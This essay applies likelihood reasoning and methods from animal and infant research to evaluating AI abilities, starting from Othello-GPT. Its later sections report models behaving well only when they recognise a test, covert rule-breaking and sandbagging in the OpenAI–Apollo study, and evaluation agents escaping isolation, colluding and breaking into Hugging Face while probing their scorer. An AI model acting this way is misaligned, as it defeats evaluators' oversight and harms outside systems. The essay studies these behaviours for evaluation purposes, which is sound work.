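Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting short decision trees to predict each unit's activity from the board. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 units in one part of the sixth layer well. In a typical rule, a move is legal because of discs on a certain diagonal. When they replaced units like these with their decision trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but removing the units seriously damaged its predictions.

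They also removed only the units for one line of discs. The network's probability for a move fell below a tenth of its original value in 29% of cases when that line made the move legal, compared with 9% when a different line did. The difference supports the rules, but the probability usually did not fall that far, so the network must have other ways of identifying legal moves. These tests also reduce the concern about dormant pathways, because the removed units are active in ordinary games.

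The network may predict some moves without using the full board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. When few squares are empty, most are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. But editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using it.

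### One description for conflicting results

Separating the two networks removes part of the conflict with the behavioural tests. The network trained on championship games treated identical boards inconsistently, while the one trained on random games passed the same test. The probes also made more errors on the championship network, misreading 9.4% of squares, or about six out of 64, compared with about one for the other network.

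The fine-tuning results, which suggested that a network trained on millions of games groups boards by their legal moves, are harder to reconcile with the probe results. But a network can represent the board without using that representation in a new task. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had an error rate of 1.7% at the seventh layer and 4.6% at the last, which suggests that the network discards some information about the board once it has found the legal moves. Further training may then build on the information about legal moves that remains. If so, training on the activity of the middle layers should help a new task generalise better by board.

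Together, the results best support the view that Othello-GPT has an accurate state representation, which it recomputes at each move with many local rules and uses mainly to find legal moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) is therefore right to treat this as an example of an internal model of an external state. On Andreas's scale, it is more like a map redrawn after every move than an orrery. Mitchell asks in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* what uses the map when it is inside the system. In Othello-GPT, the units that recognise lines of discs use it.

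The local rules may even explain the network's success on boards that cannot arise in play. Most lines on such a board are ordinary, and a unit that checks one diagonal works the same way whether or not the rest of the board is possible. A system can therefore generalise well beyond its training data without having the rules in a general form.

The evidence for a transition model is weaker. Nanda and colleagues could also decode which discs had just changed colour, so the network has information about what moves do. But this information seems to be divided among rules for particular squares, and no experiment has isolated a step that takes any board and any move and returns the next board. The edits also don't show that the network can consider what would follow if a disc were a different colour, because the researchers changed the disc and the network then predicted moves as it would for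 any other board.

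## How to weigh the evidence when evaluating an AI system

Researchers could examine Othello-GPT's internal workings because it is small and they know all the rules of Othello. People who evaluate a large commercial system can often see only its answers. They measure how well it does on a task and infer whether it has an ability, which is how the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the evaluation of cognitive capacities. A good score is strong evidence of the ability only if a system without it would be unlikely to score as well.

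### A test result as a likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* of a result is the chance of getting it from a system that has the ability, divided by the chance of getting it from a system that doesn't. We find the odds that a system has the ability by multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator gives a system a 20% chance of having a causal model, which is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A system with a causal model would pass the test 90% of the time, and one relying on shortcuts would pass 60% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability only to 27%. If the evaluator adds a control that cuts the shortcut system's chance of passing to 10%, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 and raises the probability to 69%.

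| Result | Chance with a causal model | Chance with shortcuts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a causal model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, no control | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| Pass, with control | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.69 |
| Fail, good elicitation | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Fail, poor elicitation | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.24 |

The figures for failures are for the test without the control. With good elicitation, a failure is strong evidence against a causal model. If elicitation is so poor that a system with a causal model passes only half the time, a failure slightly raises the probability that the system has one, because a shortcut system is now more likely to pass. The increase depends on the assumption that poor elicitation doesn't affect shortcuts. If it also cut the shortcut system's chance of passing to 30%, a failure would lower the probability to 0.15. In either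 case the evaluator learns little, which illustrates the objection that a failed test means nothing until somebody shows that the test brought out the system's best performance.

The shortcut system's chance of passing is usually the hardest number to estimate, because nobody knows in advance which shortcuts a test allows. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023) describes how the Winograd Schema Challenge allowed more of them than its designers intended. The test gives a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small" and asks what is too small. In the paired sentence, "large" replaces "small", and the answer changes from the suitcase to the trophy. By 2020, language models were getting over 90% right. Elazar and colleagues then removed parts of the sentences that anyone would need to work out the answer, leaving, for example,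 only "because it's too small". The models still chose the right noun more often than chance. A check like this gives evaluators a rough lower limit on how well shortcuts do, but it won't reveal shortcuts that need the whole sentence.

Several weak tests can add up to strong evidence. If ten tests each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a system relying on shortcuts would pass or fail each one independently, passing all ten would raise the probability of a causal model from 0.2 to 0.94. But if the same shortcut worked on every test, the first pass would raise the probability to 0.27 and the other nine would add nothing. Ivanova therefore recommends tests that differ in content and format, with controls for the shortcuts in each.

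### What to assume when the evidence is weak

When results fit two explanations, one default is Morgan's canon, which favours the explanation that uses the "lower" mental process. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, by Rane and colleagues, recommends the canon to AI researchers but describes it as a preference for the simplest explanation, which is a different rule. The paper also describes a 1967 experiment in which the two rules favour different explanations. Chimpanzees saw a sample and, after a short delay, had to pick the matching item from several choices. They were right more than 90% of the time, but they had learned 17 separate associations between a situation and the item to choose, rather than a general rule to look for a match. The general rule would have been simpler, but the associations were "lower" and were the correct explanation.

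The canon would have helped an observer of those chimpanzees, but it can also mislead. In a study of pigeons on the same kind of task, also described by Rane and colleagues, pigeons given 24 stimuli memorised individual answers, while those given several hundred used a general rule. An observer who followed the canon and assumed memorising wherever it could explain the results would have underestimated the second group.

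The canon is more useful as advice about where to start. Shortcuts have explained many successes by AI systems, so it is reasonable to give a causal model a low initial probability, especially on a public benchmark. The evaluator should still revise that probability as evidence comes in, and should report an unresolved result as unresolved. If the tests haven't ruled out a shortcut, that doesn't show that the system uses one.

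Deciding what to believe is also separate from deciding what to do. Suppose adding a safeguard means a loss of 1 unit, and going without it means a loss of 10 units if the system has a certain dangerous ability. The safeguard is worth having whenever the probability of the ability is above 0.1. At a probability of 0.27, the evaluator should believe that the system probably lacks the ability but still add the safeguard. The same probability would not give a researcher a similar reason to announce that a model understands causes. People who argue about the right default for AI systems may therefore agree about the evidence but disagree about which mistake would be worse.

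### Whether good behaviour can count for nothing

A stricter default is to disregard successful tests of an ability unless the system has some feature that makes the ability theoretically plausible. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, finds this rule in the work of several critics of AI, including the linguist Emily Bender and the psychologist Gary Marcus. They worry that people see minds in almost anything that talks. Bender requires *symbol grounding*, a connection between words and the things they refer to, while Marcus requires a certain kind of structured internal representation.

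If a failure would be evidence against an ability, a pass must be some evidence for it, because the evaluator's current probability is the average of the probabilities they would hold after each result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the example above, the evaluator expects a pass with a probability of 0.66, which would raise the probability of the ability from 0.2 to 0.27, and a failure with a probability of 0.34, which would lower it to 0.06. The weighted average, 0.66 × 0.27 + 0.34 × 0.06, is 0.2 after rounding.

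Rushing therefore examines a more charitable version. Let H mean that the system has the ability, E that it passes the test, and A that it has the theoretical feature. The rule then has four parts:

P(H | E) = P(H)

P(H | E, A) > P(H | A)

P(H | not E, not A) < P(H | not A)

P(H | E, A) > P(H | E)

A pass is evidence for the ability if we know the system has the feature, and a failure is evidence against the ability if we know the system lacks the feature. A pass alone is not evidence either way. If a system has passed, learning that it has the feature also makes the ability more likely.

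Rushing proves that anyone who accepts all four must also accept that P(A | not E) > P(A | E), which means the feature is more likely after a failure than after a pass. The table uses invented numbers to show why.

| | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the ability if the feature is present | 80% | 60% |
| Chance of the ability if the feature is absent | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of the feature | 20% | 44% |
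| Overall chance of the ability | 32% | 32% |

Passing the test makes the ability more likely with or without the feature. The overall chance can stay at 32% only if the feature is rarer among systems that pass than among those that fail. Rushing calls this absurd, since a rubbish bin would become more likely to have symbol grounding after failing to answer our questions. The probabilities are consistent with each other, but they conflict with the critics' own belief that the feature helps to produce the behaviour.

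The argument works against the claim that behaviour is *no* evidence. Rushing also rejects the weaker claim that it is *very little* evidence, arguing less convincingly that this claim leads to the same absurdity in most cases, or else requires us to think that sophisticated behaviour is very common. Suppose a critic puts the chance that a system has the feature at 2% after a pass and 1% after a failure. If the system has the feature, the critic thinks the chance that it has the ability is 90% after a pass and 30% after a failure, and if it lacks the feature, about 1% either way. The overall chance of the ability is then roughly 3% after a pass and 1% after a failure. These beliefs are not absurd, and a pass makes the feature more likely, but the critic's estimate of the ability changes very little. Rushing's second theorem allows this case, which is close to what critics of language models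 seem to think.

But even this critic's probability is more than twice as high after a pass as after a failure, so further independent successes should eventually change their mind. The critic should also become more doubtful that the feature is necessary. Rushing argues more generally that in cognitive science, when a system does something a theory rules out, that is evidence against the theory as well as a reason to check for shortcuts.

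### Standards that people would fail

Defenders of AI systems often complain that critics demand more of machines than of people, whose brains they don't ask to inspect. Ellie Pavlick, whom Rushing quotes, accepts that asking to see a language model's internal processing sets a higher standard, but she thinks it is appropriate for anyone who wants to use the model to explain the human mind. In her view, until researchers know how the models work, they can't claim either that the processing resembles ours or that it doesn't.

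The complaint is valid when a model fails a test. People make illegal moves in chess, miss the "all" rule on blicket machines and misjudge whether a stew on the table is cooling. If a mistake is common among people who have an ability, the same mistake in a model is weak evidence that the model lacks that ability. Ivanova recommends testing people on the same items in similar conditions, because researchers often just assume that people would do well.

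There can be a good reason to treat people's and models' successes differently. A student who passes a law exam has probably not memorised thousands of past answers, but a language model may have. If a shortcut would get 10% of people and 60% of models through, a pass is much stronger evidence that a person has the ability being tested than that a model does. An evaluator who concludes this is applying the same standard to both, but with different rival explanations to rule out. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, go further and argue that researchers should develop tests specifically for AI. Such tests would not depend on assumptions about how people learn, but researchers would still need to show that they measure what they claim to.

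### Procedures from research on babies and animals

Researchers who study babies and animals can't rely on asking their subjects to explain themselves, so they have had to develop other ways of ruling out rival explanations. Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, proposed using methods from developmental psychology to study the representations behind language models' behaviour. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* sets out six principles that Mitchell presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, and Mitchell published an article on them in *AI Magazine* in 2026:

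1. Be aware of your own tendency to see other creatures and machines as human.
2. Be sceptical of every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for its rivals.
3. Vary the test materials to see whether success carries over.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind the performance.
5. Consider whether the system has a competence that its performance hides.
6. Analyse failures, and value negative results.

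The first principle is to guard against bias in the evaluator's starting estimate. Mitchell shows a baby, a monkey and a robot that all seem to be smiling, but the monkey's expression signals terror and the robot's is a programmed response to a human face. Fluent text can mislead in the same way. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, add that researchers can also understate how similar AI systems are to people and animals, so simply assuming less similarity is not the remedy.

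Controls and varied materials reduce the chance that a system that relies on shortcuts will pass a test. One control is rarely enough, as the bouncing climber in the studies of helpers and hinderers showed. Rane and colleagues describe how Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace tested whether macaques respond to the number of shapes in a picture. More shapes usually cover a larger area, so the experimenters kept the total area the same. But then pictures with more shapes had smaller ones, and a monkey could have used their size. They ended up with seven sets of pictures, each designed to remove a way of succeeding without using number. An AI benchmark that controls only for word frequency would rule out far fewer shortcuts.

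Rane and colleagues suggest a way to report a success without claiming too much about the mechanism behind it. Animal researchers say that adult meerkats "functionally" teach their young, because they bring injured prey to pups that can't yet hunt and do so less as the pups grow. The word leaves open whether the adults represent what the pups know. A model that correctly answered new questions about interventions could similarly be said to have "functional" causal reasoning. This label is useful for a result like GPT-5.5's on CLadder, as long as readers don't take it as a claim about the model's internal mechanisms. Dennett would see less need for the qualifier, but he would still want to know how broadly the model succeeds.

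The fifth principle raises the chance that a capable system will pass, which makes failure stronger evidence that a system lacks the ability. Rane and colleagues recommend being adversarial towards one's theory but not towards the animal. They suggest that testing language models on physical reasoning may hide abilities the models could use elsewhere, since the models have no direct experience of the physical world. That would be a poor reason to skip such tests when the question is whether a model understands physical causes. An evaluator can present the task in a form the model can take in, such as a scene described in words, and still test that understanding.

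Failures can also reveal how a system usually works. Mitchell cites a study by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. If a system only followed the right procedure, the likelihood of the answer should not affect its accuracy. The pattern suggests that tendencies GPT-4 learned from predicting text affect its answers, though it could still be partly following the procedure.

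Ivanova's 14 recommendations also cover problems that don't arise in tests of babies or pigeons. A model may have trained on the test itself, its developer may change it between runs, and an evaluator may mark the answers with another language model that does poorly on the same items. Ivanova thinks basic research should favour open models because outsiders can't fully check the training data of closed commercial ones, but accepts that tests of closed models matter for safety and practical use.

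Weighing the evidence this way requires published follow-up experiments. Psychologists argued over the helper and hinderer studies for 17 years. Mitchell complains that reviewers at AI conferences tend to dismiss follow-up experiments as "incremental", but a follow-up control may do more to settle a question than a new benchmark.

### Does a model represent that it is being tested?

Evaluators could mistake an unsafe model for a safe one if it behaves well only when it recognises a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unsafe model passes 90% of the safety tests it recognises and 20% of those it doesn't, while a safe model always passes. If the unsafe model recognises 80% of the tests, it passes 76% of them, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.76, or about 1.3, in favour of safety. If the tests are more realistic and it recognises only 10% of them, it passes 27%, and the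 ratio rises to about 3.7.

The claim is about a state representation, here information about whether the current situation is a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported on training designed to reduce *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were being evaluated. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so they could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

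A sentence such as "this may be a test" is direct evidence only that the model writes such sentences. Evaluators also need to know how often it writes them in real use. If it wrote them in 30% of tests and 25% of real tasks, they would barely distinguish the two (a ratio of 1.2). If it wrote them in 2% of real tasks, the ratio would be 15, and the model would clearly be responding to something that differs between tests and real use. Even if the sentence changes what the model does next, this doesn't show that the model can recognise a test, because the sentence might work like an instruction. The model may have learned to be careful after any text that mentions a test, including its own.

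An evaluator can avoid relying on what the model writes by comparing its behaviour in matched settings. The evaluator gives the model the same task twice, once with signs of a test, such as an obviously invented company name, and once with realistic details. The two versions should be equally long and difficult. Otherwise the comparison has the same flaw as the lamp experiment, in which the adult's posture changed along with her reasons. The model might also be responding to a single cue, as Hans did to a moving head, so the evaluator should use many unrelated signs of a test and measure many kinds of behaviour. If an invented name, an implausible deadline and a statement that the session is an exercise all changed the model's behaviour in the same way, one internal variable for "test" would explain this better than a separate association for each cue. The comparison would be stronger if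 it also included apparent signs of a test that the model has good reason to discount.

Researchers with access to the model's activations can look for a variable that represents being tested. They could train a probe on some cues that the model is being tested and check whether it works on others, then edit the variable while keeping the prompt the same. If the model represents being tested and uses this information, turning the variable down in an obvious test should make it behave as it does in a realistic version of that test. Edits of the same size in random directions should not have this effect. An edit can still work through a pathway that is normally inactive, so the researchers should also check that the variable changes between ordinary tests and real tasks without being edited.

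If the three kinds of evidence agree, the model very likely has a state representation. This would not show that it has a causal model of testing, which requires information about what follows from a test result. To check for one, evaluators could tell the model in some runs that a low score leads to retraining and in others that it leads to nothing, then see whether its behaviour changes as its apparent goal predicts. A model that had only learned to be careful in tests would behave the same in both cases.

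### What METR could learn from transcripts

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a brief independent investigation in August. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

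If a transcript, the record of what an agent wrote and did, shows the agent repeatedly looking for information about a scorer, that is good evidence that the agent has information that a scorer exists, at least in its written notes. Transcripts can also help distinguish between two possible motives for the search, because the motives would lead to different actions. An agent that wants answers should look for them and submit them when it finds them, while one that wants to understand the scoring should keep investigating even when it could easily get the answers. Investigators can check these predictions against the agent's recorded actions without relying on its stated reasons.

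When agents read one another's messages, an investigator trying to identify a motive might learn little more from 700 agents' explanations than from a few. The explanations are not independent, and one that an agent wrote early on could turn up in hundreds of transcripts. If the agents were also copies of the same model, they would share any tendency to describe their actions in a certain way.

The claim that the agents acted to understand the scorer implies that they would have behaved differently without one. The transcripts alone can't establish this, because they also fit another explanation, that the agents would have explored whatever they could reach and described it in terms of the task they had. METR was therefore right to write "seemed". To separate the two explanations, researchers could rerun the evaluation in a sealed simulation, telling some agents that there is no score, telling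 others exactly how the scoring works, and giving the rest the original instructions. The behaviour should largely disappear in the first two groups if curiosity about the scorer drove it. OpenAI did not need to wait for that result before improving its containment, because the agents had broken out whatever their reasons were.
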